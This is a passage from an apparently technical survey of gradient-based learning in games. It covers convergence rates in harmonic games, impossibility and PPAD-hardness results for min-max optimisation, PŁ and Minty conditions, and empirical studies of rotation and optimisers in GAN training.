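for every ω. This is the identity that keeps players of xy on a circle, except that it allows unequal weights and refers only to particular centres. The weights make a difference. If we triple the second player's losses in matching pennies, the game is neither zero-sum nor monotone, but it is still harmonic with weights 3 and 1. Harmonic games may also have a nonlinear v and a non-convex set of equilibria.

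Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader converges linearly in these games. Each player keeps a running total z of its gradients, corrected as in OG,

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − 2ηv(ωₜ) + ηv(ωₜ₋₁),

and plays the ω that minimises Q(ω) − zₜ₊₁·ω. The regulariser Q is a convex function that keeps every probability positive. If Q is the negative entropy, the method is optimistic multiplicative weights. Let D be the Bregman divergence of Q, a measure of distance that behaves like a squared distance near the limit ω∞. Then

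D(ω∞, ωₜ₊₁) ≤ 2κ D(ω∞, ω₀) exp(−γη²t), for η ≤ 1/(880LBcκ).

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight mᵢ, B bounds the size of v, and c limits how quickly the geometry of Q changes. The positive constant γ depends on the game, Q and the starting point, and is unrelated to the singular-value bound used elsewhere.

The proof also needs a regularity condition, roughly that v changes at a non-zero rate in every relevant direction around each equilibrium the players can reach. The condition always holds if v is linear, as in networks of matrix games between pairs of players. The equilibrium need not be unique, and the theorem identifies which one the players reach from a given start.

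The mechanism is the same as on xy, with a weighted version of D in place of the squared distance. The optimistic step is close enough to a proximal point step to decrease this weighted D. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also proved that when v is linear, players without optimism move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

The theorem proves that the rate is linear, which earlier work had left open, but its constants make the guarantee too weak for planning the length of a training run. Even if L, B, c and κ all equal 1, their smallest permitted values, η can be at most 1/880, and a thousandfold reduction in D is guaranteed only after about 5.9 million/γ steps.

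Every finite game splits into a potential part and a harmonic part, much as J splits into S and A, so a rate that held for all mixtures of the two would hold for every finite game. There are strong reasons to doubt that any practical method could achieve such a rate.

### Games in which no reasonable method converges

Consider the zero-sum game in which the first player's loss is

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

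If the players move continuously and r is their distance from the origin, r²/2 changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴. This rate is positive when 0 < r < 1 and negative when r > √2, so the players end up in the ring between these two radii and stay there. They never converge, because the only stationary point is the origin, which lies outside the ring.

Letcher (2020) proved in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* that discrete methods also fail to converge in this game from almost every starting point. With small enough step sizes, this holds for simultaneous and alternating gradient descent, EG, OG, consensus optimisation, SGA, LOLA and SOS, all of which remain bounded. Converging to the origin would also be a failure, because each player would be at a local maximum of the loss it is meant to minimise.

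Letcher's main theorem applies to all *reasonable* methods, including any not yet invented. A method is reasonable if it stops only at stationary points and, with suitable settings, almost never converges to a *strict maximum*, where S has only negative eigenvalues. A single smooth loss that grows to infinity in every direction always has a minimum. Letcher constructed a two-player game in which both losses grow in this way and the players' interaction is zero-sum, but the only stationary point is a strict maximum. In this game, a reasonable method must either drive both losses to infinity or keep moving without converging. In 1,000 runs with a step size of 0.01, all the methods tested cycled.

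Requiring a good stationary point doesn't help. For any reasonable method and any fixed, bounded and continuous distribution of starting points, there is a similar game whose only stationary point is a strict minimum, where S has only positive eigenvalues, but the method still misses that minimum with probability as close to one as we like. The minimum attracts players only from a tiny region around it.

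Every convergence proof so far has depended on a quantity that shrinks. A corollary shows that in these games, a reasonable method whose iterates stay bounded has no continuous measure of progress that is bounded below and falls at every step until the method stops.

Letcher rules out only a universal guarantee. Monotone games are unaffected, and whether GANs or other large games cycle in this way remains open. The counterexamples may rarely matter if minima with large regions of attraction are common in practice.

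### The impossibility theorem for game dynamics

Letcher's games may have no equilibrium. Finite games always have one in mixed strategies, but *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) presents a game with three actions per player for which no rule is Nash convergent, in discrete or continuous time. The result covers every deterministic, continuous rule that takes the players' current strategies to their next ones and leaves all Nash equilibria fixed. Such a rule is Nash convergent if some continuous function V decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

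The obstacle is topological. This game's equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies. If V existed, the rule would eventually carry the whole space into a thin tube around the loop, while the loop stayed fixed. We can contract the loop to a point within the whole space. Applying the rule to every stage of that contraction would contract the loop inside the tube, which is impossible because the tube has a hole.

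The theorem excludes less than the paper's title may suggest, because loops of equilibria occur only in degenerate games, which have measure zero. For any nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium by picking one and moving straight toward it. The theorem also does not apply to random rules, and it covers rules with memory, such as OG, only under further assumptions. A version for approximate equilibria holds for a set of games with positive measure, but it requires every approximate equilibrium to be stationary. For payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this version covers approximation errors up to about 0.09 (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, preprint).

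Heading straight for an equilibrium is useless as a learning method, since one has to know the equilibrium already. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore argue that the real barrier is computing each step. They showed that one can find any equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. So if we could efficiently compute the direction in which the straight-line rule moves, we could efficiently find an equilibrium. This would imply P = PPAD, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. (PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.)

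Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if any rule with easily computed steps converges to a Nash equilibrium in all games, even in exponentially many steps, then P = PPAD. They prove a weaker result for rules with an efficiently computable V, and explain why standard proof techniques are unlikely to settle the full conjecture. A gradient step is easy to compute in a finite game of this kind, so if the conjecture is true and P ≠ PPAD, no deterministic gradient rule of the kind they consider can reach a Nash equilibrium in every finite game, at any speed.

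### Correlated equilibrium

Players can reach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which is a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium, at a known rate. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution determines all the players' actions, and no player could gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. In a correlated equilibrium, players could not gain by deviating even after learning their own assigned action. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose independently.

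Regret links learning to coarse correlated equilibria. A player's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action against the same moves by the others. If every player's regret after T rounds is at most R, then the record of play, with all rounds weighted equally, is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of R/T. In a finite game, each player's loss is linear in its own probabilities. If these probabilities lie in a set of diameter d and the gradients have length at most G, projected gradient descent with step size d/(G√T) keeps regret to at most dG√T, whatever the others do. If every player uses this method, the error therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T, for any number of players and however their interests align or conflict.

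These averaged guarantees don't require monotonicity or convergence of the players' strategies. Milionis and colleagues note that they can hold while play diverges, cycles or is chaotic.

However, the average has to be over joint play. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who waits loses 1, a driver who goes loses nothing if the other waits, and both lose 10 if both go. If they alternate, each loses 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for always waiting and 5 for always going, so the average of their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If we average each driver's behaviour separately, each goes half the time independently of the other. They then crash in a quarter of rounds and lose 3 on average, though either could lose only 1 by always waiting.

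In two-player zero-sum games, the players' separate averages form a Nash equilibrium, which is why averaged iterates worked there. With partly shared interests, players can use the guarantee only if they store their past strategies and all play the ones from the same randomly chosen round. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because the regret bound for gradient descent requires each player's loss to be convex in that player's own parameters.

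## What can be guaranteed when the losses are not convex?

Gradient descent on a single non-convex loss may miss the global minimum, but it still finds a stationary point at a known rate. Letcher's examples show that this guarantee does not extend to non-convex games. Even when the players converge to a stationary point, it may not be an equilibrium.

### Stable points that are not equilibria

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, give an example with three parameters. The generator controls θ₁ and θ₂, the discriminator controls φ, and their losses are

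ℓ_G = (θ₂ − φθ₁ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ + φθ₂ − 1)²,

ℓ_D = φ(5θ₁ + 4θ₂ − 9).

Every gradient is zero at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, φ = 0. With φ fixed at 0, the generator's loss is (θ₂ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ − 1)². This is a saddle, and the generator could lower its loss by changing θ₁ in either direction, so the point is not a Nash equilibrium. The rows of J at this point are (−1, 0, −1), (0, 2, −2) and (5, 4, 0), and its eigenvalues are about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i. All the real parts are positive, so the players still converge to this point from anywhere nearby if their steps are small enough.

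The discriminator holds the generator in place. If θ₁ rises above 1, φ starts to fall, which rotates the saddle until the generator's previous descent direction leads uphill. Berard and colleagues compare the generator to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off a stationary saddle, but a fast enough rotation traps it at the centre. They distinguish this *dynamic* stability from the *static* stability of an equilibrium, where each player's loss is at a minimum when the other players' parameters are fixed. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium with strict curvature for both players is always also dynamically stable.

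Such a point can still be useful. Berard and colleagues report evidence that GANs trained on images end up at one and produce good samples.

### Cycles without a stationary point

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to the bilinear game:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The origin is the only stationary point. In continuous time, half the squared distance from it changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). For small ε the players move almost in circles, and over one turn at squared distance s, y² averages s/2 and y⁴ averages 3s²/8. These averages are equal at s = 4/3. Smaller circles grow and larger ones shrink, so the players end up on a cycle of radius about 1.15, however small ε is.

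EG and OG converge on the exact bilinear game but not on this one, at least if their steps shrink towards zero. The correction that distinguishes EG from the plain gradient method is proportional to the step size, so it fades as the steps shrink, and all these methods eventually follow the same continuous motion. Hsieh and colleagues proved that, with noisy gradients and small enough steps, a cycle that attracts the continuous motion also attracts the plain gradient method, EG and OG with probability as close to one as we like, provided they start near it. Alternating updates don't help, nor does giving one player several steps for each step of the other. In simulations, Adam and several methods that use second derivatives also failed on these examples.

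Their second example is

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + q(x) − q(y), with q(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

The game has a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.4), with two cycles around it. The inner cycle repels the players and the outer one attracts them, so players who start outside the inner cycle are very unlikely to reach the stationary point. Hsieh and colleagues describe this point as desirable, but it is another stable point that is not an equilibrium, because the second player, who maximises f, is at a local minimum in y there.

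Hsieh and colleagues do not suggest that such cycles are the main reason why GAN training fails.

### How hard is it to find any stationary point?

If every parameter must lie between 0 and 1, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stationary point exists. The difficulty is finding an approximate one, where no player has a feasible first-order improvement larger than ε.

For a single non-convex loss, projected gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε² gradients, regardless of the number of parameters d. If f is non-convex in x but concave in y, the number is still polynomial in d and 1/ε, and *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) presents a method for this class whose gradient count is optimal to leading order. But if f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, Bernasconi and colleagues proved in May 2026 that every algorithm must query f and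 its gradient a number of times that is exponential in a power of d. This bound holds even when ε shrinks only polynomially as d grows and the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries, and the proof relies on no unproved conjecture.

The bound concerns algorithms that can only query f. An algorithm that can read the formula for f might do better, and the evidence about this case comes from the complexity class PPAD. Its defining problem is a puzzle about a directed graph with 2ᴺ nodes, in which each node has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. The graph therefore consists of separate lines and loops. Two small circuits compute the node before and the node after any given node. The task is to find another endpoint, given the start of one line. One must exist because a line that starts also has to end, but following the arrows may take exponentially many steps. A problem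 is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient way to solve all such puzzles.

Minimisation is easier than min-max optimisation because the loss falls along the optimisation path and so acts as a potential function. Minimisation becomes hard when ε is exponentially small in d, but min-max problems are already hard at much coarser accuracy. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, describe GDA as a pure fixed-point problem with no such potential function.

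Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis had already proved PPAD-hardness and an exponential query bound in 2021, but only for players who share a constraint, so that one player's move limits what the other may do. Their proof, and later simplifications of it, used functions of the form

f(x, y) = F(x)·(x − y),

with a constraint that keeps x close to y. The gradient in y is −F(x), and the gradient in x is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y. The constraint makes that extra term negligible, so a stationary point solves the variational inequality for F, which is PPAD-hard. But this f is linear in y, so the problem is non-convex-concave. If each player had its own separate constraints, as is usual in machine learning, a polynomial number of gradients would be enough. The hardness came from the shared constraint.

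In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each parameter ranges over [0, 1] independently of the others.

### How the new proofs work

Earlier proofs that equilibria are hard to compute make one player imitate the other. This fails in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by reducing the distance between them, the other gains by increasing it. The new proof uses the resulting chase. With the term M(x − y)², where x and y are between 0 and 1, gradient steps move both players in the same direction at the same speed, so unless they start at the same point, both end up at the same bound, 0 or 1. The bounds therefore bring x and y together without a shared constraint.

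Bernasconi and Castiglioni use such pairs to encode a circuit whose gates feed back into one another. Each node has its own pairs (x, y), and a pair represents 1 if x and y are apart and 0 if they are together. A gate gives its output pairs an incentive that depends on its input pairs. Unfortunately, the output pairs also influence the input pairs, which adds a chase term of unknown strength Δ to the input pairs.

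The remedy is to make many guesses at Δ. Each node gets n copies of its pair. Copy i has a chase term of strength Mᵢ, and the Mᵢ are spread evenly over a wide range of positive and negative values. In most copies the chase term dominates and pushes the pair together, which limits Δ to order log n. The range of the Mᵢ grows faster than log n, so Mᵢ almost cancels Δ in some copies. In those copies, the gate's incentive determines the outcome.

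Representing a 1 requires an incentive that drives x and y apart, but a fixed-point argument shows that some equilibrium with x = y always remains. The proof therefore makes finding any of these unwanted equilibria require solving a second PPAD-hard problem, a linear variational inequality. Any stationary point of the whole game then solves either the circuit or the inequality. For the May query bound, Bernasconi and colleagues added a gate whose output the algorithm can learn only by querying.

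Min-max optimization can be hard even when the objective is simple. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. The gradient of a quadratic is linear, so without bounds on the variables one could find a stationary point by solving a system of linear equations. The hard part must be working out which variables end up at a bound. Neural network weights usually have no bounds, so this result doesn't apply to them directly.

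The number of queries needed also depends on the number of variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that with one variable per player, every deterministic algorithm needs at least order 1/√ε queries in the worst case. But a grid search with order 1/ε² points always succeeds in this case, so the number of queries grows exponentially only as the number of variables increases.

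Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that computational hardness is a more fundamental reason why GANs are difficult to train. The theorems don't establish this, because they concern worst-case functions built to encode circuits, and nobody has shown that a typical network contains anything similar. The theorems do rule out an efficient method for all smooth games, so a convergence rate requires further assumptions.

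### When one player has no bad stationary points

One such assumption makes the second player's problem easy. Let Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y), the worst case for the first player. The one-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition requires a μ > 0 such that

½‖∇_y f(x, y)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(x) − f(x, y))

for all x and y. If the gradient in y is zero, y must be a best reply, even though f need not be concave in y. The condition also gives a linear rate for the second player alone. With x fixed, a gradient step of size 1/L raises f by at least ‖∇_y f‖²/(2L), so it shrinks the shortfall Φ(x) − f(x, y) by a factor of at least 1 − μ/L.

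The goal is now a stationary point of Φ, which suits adversarial training, where Φ is the loss under the worst attack. Such a point need not be an equilibrium. For example, take

f(x, y) = 2xy − x² − y²/2.

The best reply to x is y = 2x, so Φ(x) = x² and the first player should choose x = 0. But if y stays at 0, f is −x², and the first player could lower its loss by moving in either direction.

If both players use the same small step size in this game, they move away from the origin, because the eigenvalues of J have real part −½. The second player needs a larger step size, and the players converge whenever it is more than twice the first player's. In the quadratic problems that An and Lu studied, by contrast, giving one player a larger step size brought no clear benefit.

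Existing proofs for GDA under the one-sided PŁ condition use a step-size ratio r of order κ², where κ = L/μ. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that GDA with a ratio of smaller order can fail to find a stationary point, even with exact gradients. A large ratio slows the first player down. The second player's step size can't be much larger than 1/L without causing instability, so the first player has to use a step size of about 1/(rL), even when crossing a long, gentle slope of Φ.

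The table gives the number of gradients needed to reduce ‖∇Φ‖ to ε, omitting factors that depend on L and the starting point. Smoothed GDA also pulls x towards a slowly moving average of its past values.

| Method | Exact gradients | Additional gradients with noise of variance σ² |
|---|---|---|
| GDA with the best fixed ratio | κ²/ε² | κ⁴σ²/ε⁴ |
| Smoothed alternating GDA, up to logarithmic factors | κ/ε² | κ²σ²/ε⁴ |
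| Lower bound for all first-order methods | κ/ε² | – |

The GDA row is both an upper and a lower bound if the step sizes never increase. Ignoring constants, smoothing improves the guarantee for κ = 100 by a factor of about 100 with exact gradients and about 10,000 when noise dominates.

If both players satisfy a PŁ condition, every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium, but GDA may still fail to converge unless the players' speeds are adjusted. Mourrat (2026) constructed a counterexample in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*. Near the origin, its function is about 0.127x² + xy − 0.127y², so players who start there spiral inwards. Further out, the function changes shape so that players moving in continuous time follow closed curves around the equilibrium forever. This can happen even if f is strongly convex in x. The two PŁ inequalities constrain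 how each player's loss changes with that player's own variables, but they don't ensure that the joint motion heads towards the equilibrium. GDA does converge if one player moves sufficiently faster than the other. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) extends the condition to n players, also with a linear rate.

### Can a neural network satisfy the PŁ condition?

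Nobody can check the inequality directly during training, because it contains Φ(x), the maximum that the second player is still looking for. But for some very wide networks, one can prove before training that the inequality is likely to hold.

Suppose a player's loss is strongly convex, with constant m, in the outputs z of its network on the training data. The loss is usually not convex in the weights θ. By the chain rule, the gradient in θ is Dᵀ times the gradient in z, where D is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the network has more weights than outputs and the singular values of D are at least s, then

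‖∇_θ ℓ‖² ≥ s²‖∇_z ℓ‖² ≥ 2ms²(ℓ − min ℓ),

which is a PŁ condition with μ = ms². It weakens as s approaches zero, and this can happen during training even if s is large at the start.

In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) ruled this out for two-layer networks with smooth activations and suitable random initial weights. They bounded the length of the path the players follow under alternating GDA. If the networks are wide enough, the path is too short for s to fall far. With high probability, the players then reach a duality gap of ε in a number of steps proportional to (L/μ)³ log(1/ε). Here L and μ describe the loss as a function of the outputs.

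The width must be of order μ²n³/d₀ for n training examples with d₀ inputs each, apart from logarithmic factors. Comparable results for ordinary minimisation need a width of only order n. For 50,000 small colour images with 3,072 inputs, n³/d₀ is about 40 billion hidden units. The theorem also requires the players' outputs to interact bilinearly. A GAN doesn't fit this form unless its discriminator is very simple, because the generator's output is the discriminator's input. The theorem shows that training can converge at a linear rate with non-convex networks, but it doesn't cover the networks people train in practice.

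### The Minty condition

Monotonicity constrains v at every pair of points. The Minty condition compares every point with a single solution: there must be some ω* for which

v(ω)·(ω − ω*) ≥ 0 for every allowed ω.

A gradient step then never points away from ω*, although v may still be non-monotone. The proof of EG's best-iterate bound in monotone games uses monotonicity only in this form, so the bound still holds. Without constraints, EG reaches a point with ‖v‖ ≤ ε within order 1/ε² steps. With constraints, Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025) proved in *On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* that EG and Popov's form of OG converge to a solution, at least along a subsequence of their iterates.

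In *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) reduced the dependence on accuracy from a power of 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε). Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every Minty solution. The Minty inequality at the ellipsoid's centre ω places all of these solutions on one side of a plane through ω, so the algorithm can cut away the other half and enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. These cuts alone can fail because the set of Minty solutions may have no volume. The algorithm therefore first takes a gradient step from ω and uses v at the new point to define the plane, much as EG does. If ω isn't already an approximate solution, this plane leaves a margin between ω and the Minty solutions, so the ellipsoid cannot shrink for ever.

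The running time is polynomial in d, log(1/ε) and log L, which makes this the first polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibria in harmonic games. It is of little use for training large networks, because describing an ellipsoid in d dimensions takes a matrix of d² numbers, which is a trillion for a network with a million weights.

Deciding whether a problem satisfies the Minty condition is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general test. For neural networks, a symmetry argument makes the condition implausible. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its parameters but not its outputs, so if ω* is a Minty solution, every reordered copy is one too. The Minty inequality is linear in ω*, so any average of Minty solutions is also a Minty solution. Averaging over all reorderings gives a solution in which the hidden units within each layer are identical, so each layer can do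 no more than a single unit could. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) points out that a Minty solution of an unconstrained min-max problem is always a Nash equilibrium. The condition can therefore hold in such a problem only if there is an equilibrium in which the networks are equivalent to ones with a single hidden unit per layer.

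### The weak Minty condition and its limit

The weak Minty condition allows some violation, as long as it is small where the gradients are small:

v(ω)·(ω − ω*) ≥ −δ‖v(ω)‖².

(Arefizadeh and Nedić use the same name for a version with ‖ω − ω*‖² on the right.) EG can tolerate this if its trial step is longer than its update. Let the trial step be 1/L, so that u = ω − v(ω)/L, and let the update be ω⁺ = ω − ηv(u). Then

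v(u)·(ω − ω*) = v(u)·(u − ω*) + v(u)·v(ω)/L.

The first term on the right is at least −δ‖v(u)‖². By the Lipschitz condition, ‖v(u) − v(ω)‖ is at most ‖v(ω)‖, and squaring this shows that v(u)·v(ω) is at least ½‖v(u)‖². Putting these into the expansion of the squared distance gives

‖ω⁺ − ω*‖² ≤ ‖ω − ω*‖² − η(1/L − 2δ − η)‖v(u)‖².

The players approach ω* if δ is below 1/(2L) and η is below 1/L − 2δ. If they start at distance R from ω* and η is half its limit, at least one trial point within T steps satisfies

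‖v(u)‖² ≤ 4L²R²/((1 − 2δL)²T).

This is the same 1/T rate as under the Minty condition, but the constant grows without bound as δ approaches 1/(2L). At δ = 0.45/L, the guarantee requires 100 times as many steps as at δ = 0.

For a trial step of 1/L, this limit is exact. In the game

f(x, y) = −(a/2)x² + bxy + (a/2)y², with a = L/2 and b = (√3/2)L,

the condition holds with δ = 1/(2L). The gradient at the trial point is then exactly perpendicular to the direction of the origin, so every update moves the players outwards. Dong and colleagues note that later methods have widened the permitted range of δ. Choudhury (2025), in *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization*, replaced the fixed constant L with a bound that may grow with ‖v‖, but obtained only local convergence for weak Minty problems.

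The condition guarantees a stationary point, which may be bad for both players. In the game above with a smaller a, EG converges to the origin, where each player is at the worst point of its own objective. Hsieh and colleagues' game xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4) satisfies the weak condition relative to the origin with δ = ε. For small ε, EG with a fixed, long trial step and a short update therefore leaves the cycle and converges to the origin, where the second player is at a local minimum of f although it is trying to maximise f. This game has no equilibrium, so no method could have reached one.

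Networks are no more likely to satisfy the weak condition with δ below 1/(2L) than the original condition. The inequality is still linear in ω* and still implies v(ω*) = 0, so the averaged networks, whose hidden units are identical, would again have to be a stationary point.

### A penalty method with a local condition

Dong and colleagues avoid comparing every point with one solution. Their method, published in September 2026, turns the game into a minimisation problem over x and y together. For a constant p > L, let

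G(x, y) = max over w of [f(x, w) − (p/2)‖w − y‖²] − f(x, y).

This is the most the second player could gain by moving from y if it had to pay a quadratic charge for the distance. It is zero exactly when ∇_y f = 0. The inner problem is strongly concave, so gradient ascent solves it quickly. The method then runs gradient descent on

P(x, y) = f(x, y) + cG(x, y),

with a large but fixed weight c. Because P is an ordinary smooth loss, each step makes progress, as in any minimisation.

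A stationary point of P is not always a stationary point of the game. Dong and colleagues rule this out by requiring the matrix of second derivatives of f in y to have no zero eigenvalue wherever ∇_y f is zero in the relevant region, which must be bounded. The eigenvalues may have either sign, so the second player may have local maxima, minima and saddles. Under these conditions, the method finds a point where the players' gradient norms add up to at most ε, using on the order of 1/ε² gradients, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the rate for a single non-convex loss, though the constant grows as an eigenvalue approaches zero.

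Large networks tend to violate this local condition because it rules out flat directions, which the PŁ condition allows. They violate the PŁ condition by having bad stationary points, which the local condition allows. Flat directions arise, for example, in a discriminator made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so a stationary point normally has a flat direction and hence a zero eigenvalue. The local condition is more plausible when the second player chooses a change to an input, as in adversarial training. It can be tested there by computing eigenvalues at the stationary points found, but this doesn't cover points that the search has missed.

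The bad stationary points also matter in practice. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an adversary chooses a label u between −5 and 5, and the learner's loss is

½(x − u)² + 10x² + 23(cos x − 1).

After they rewrite the game in the form their method needs, f equals (y − x)² + 10x² + 23(cos x − 1) over a region around the origin. The adversary should maximise f over y, but y = x is a local minimum of f in y, and the local condition permits it. Descent on P can therefore settle at x = y ≈ 0.90, where the adversary's label matches the learner's prediction and the loss is about −0.6. Both gradients are zero there, but the adversary could raise the loss to about 16.8 by choosing u = −5.

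## Do GANs train as the theory predicts?

In 2019, Berard and colleagues computed the game vector field v and the game Jacobian J for trained image GANs. They found that the GANs settle at points that are not equilibria and that the players rotate around these points. Earlier evidence for rotation came mainly from theory and from games with few parameters.

### Measuring rotation in trained networks

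Berard and colleagues tested the usual GAN loss, where the generator maximises log D(G(z)), and WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty that pushes the slope of the discriminator towards one. They trained on 10,000 numbers drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

In the Gaussian mixture experiment, each player was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained with exact gradients. ‖v‖ fell to a low level under extragradient (EG) but kept fluctuating under the plain gradient method, with no sign of convergence. This agrees with the theory, though only for very small networks without gradient noise.

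The image experiments used Adam and ExtraAdam. Adam is a standard optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, and ExtraAdam adds an extragradient trial step.

To detect rotation, they drew a straight line in parameter space from the initial parameters to the best ones found in training, and a little beyond. At points along this line, they computed the cosine of the angle between the line and the players' next gradient step, which they call the *path-angle*. If there is only attraction, the step points forwards before the end point and backwards after it, so the cosine switches from 1 to −1. If there is only rotation, the step is perpendicular to the line except near the end. There, the line slightly misses the centre of rotation, and where it passes closest, the players' circular path runs parallel to it, so the cosine has a narrow bump.

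All the GANs showed the bump. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it came with a change of sign, so these networks had both rotation and attraction. Many eigenvalues of J had large imaginary parts, which confirmed this. With the usual loss, the eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, while with WGAN-GP they spread further to the right, where attraction is stronger. Berard and colleagues suggest that this may explain why WGAN-GP performed slightly better.

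They then computed the curvature of each player's loss with the other player fixed. The generator was never at a local minimum, because its loss always had at least one direction of clearly negative curvature. On CIFAR-10 with the usual loss, the discriminator was at a saddle too. The networks still produced good images. Most end points appeared to be stable for the two players together, like the centre of the rotating saddle described earlier. The few unstable ones scored about as well as the stable ones.

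The evidence for rotation and for saddles is strong, because one large eigenvalue of the right kind is enough to prove either. The evidence for stability is weaker. J is too big to store, so Berard and colleagues computed only its largest eigenvalues and could have missed a small one with a negative real part. The smallest real part also limits the local convergence rate, so we cannot tell from their measurements how fast the players were converging.

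### Optimisers designed for games

Since rotation does occur, methods that counteract it should help. Most tests of these methods use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images' features in a pretrained image classifier. A lower FID is better.

Gidel and colleagues introduced ExtraAdam in their work on variational inequalities. It feeds both of EG's gradients into Adam's running averages, and a variant saves computation by reusing the previous trial gradient, as OG does. They proved rates for EG and OG without Adam, but did not prove that either converges when combined with Adam.

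Lookahead-Minmax, from Chavdarova and colleagues, lets any optimiser run for k steps and then moves both players part of the way back:

ω ← ω + α(ω̃ − ω),

where ω̃ is the point reached after the k steps. On f = xy this can make even simultaneous gradient steps converge. With η = 0.1, the players complete about half a turn in 31 steps and end up almost opposite their starting point. The midpoint (α = 0.5) is then close to the centre, and the distance to the equilibrium falls by 91%. But after 63 steps the players have completed a full turn and are 37% further out than they began, so moving back halfway still leaves them 18% further out. A GAN has many modes that rotate at different speeds, and no single k can suit them all in this way.

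Chavdarova and colleagues used Adam to train each combination five times for 500,000 iterations. The table gives the mean of the best FID from each run. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and "averaged" refers to an exponential moving average of the weights, which gives recent weights more influence.

| Dataset and weights | Alternating steps | Alternating with Lookahead | EG | EG with Lookahead |
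|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, current | 21.37 | 16.74 | 18.49 | 15.25 |
| CIFAR-10, averaged | 16.92 | 13.98 | 15.47 | 14.68 |
| SVHN, current | 7.84 | 3.87 | 4.08 | 3.20 |
| SVHN, averaged | 6.83 | 3.28 | 3.22 | 3.16 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32, current | 15.63 | 14.37 | 15.48 | 14.53 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32, averaged | 14.16 | 13.06 | 14.15 | 14.13 |

Lookahead improved every score here without extra gradients. EG took twice as much computation per iteration as alternating steps, and its results were much better on SVHN, moderately better on CIFAR-10 and barely better on ImageNet.

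These improvements in image quality need not mean faster convergence. On all three datasets, the runs without Lookahead eventually diverged, so their best scores come from before that point. Runs with Lookahead diverged only a few times, and later. The table therefore mostly shows that a more stable method has longer to find a good generator. On MNIST, where ordinary training is stable, EG and alternating steps both had an FID of 0.094, and adding Lookahead to either reduced it to 0.053.

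There is also some direct evidence about the dynamics. With large k, the scores improved sharply after each backward move, which Chavdarova and colleagues take as confirmation of rotation. Noise could produce the same pattern, since moving back also averages out random errors. On MNIST, the eigenvalues of J showed no rotation after training with Lookahead, but the final parameters were not at a stable stationary point.

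Weight averaging shows most clearly that image quality can improve without better convergence. It lowered the CIFAR-10 score of alternating steps from 21.37 to 16.92 without changing the training steps. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* explains how this works in a bilinear game. If the players circle the equilibrium, their exponential average circles it too, but with a radius that shrinks to zero as the average covers a longer period. On xy, with alternating steps of 0.1 and an average that keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, this radius is about 1% of the players' own. Averaging does not bring the players themselves any closer to the equilibrium, and it cannot fix a run that diverges.

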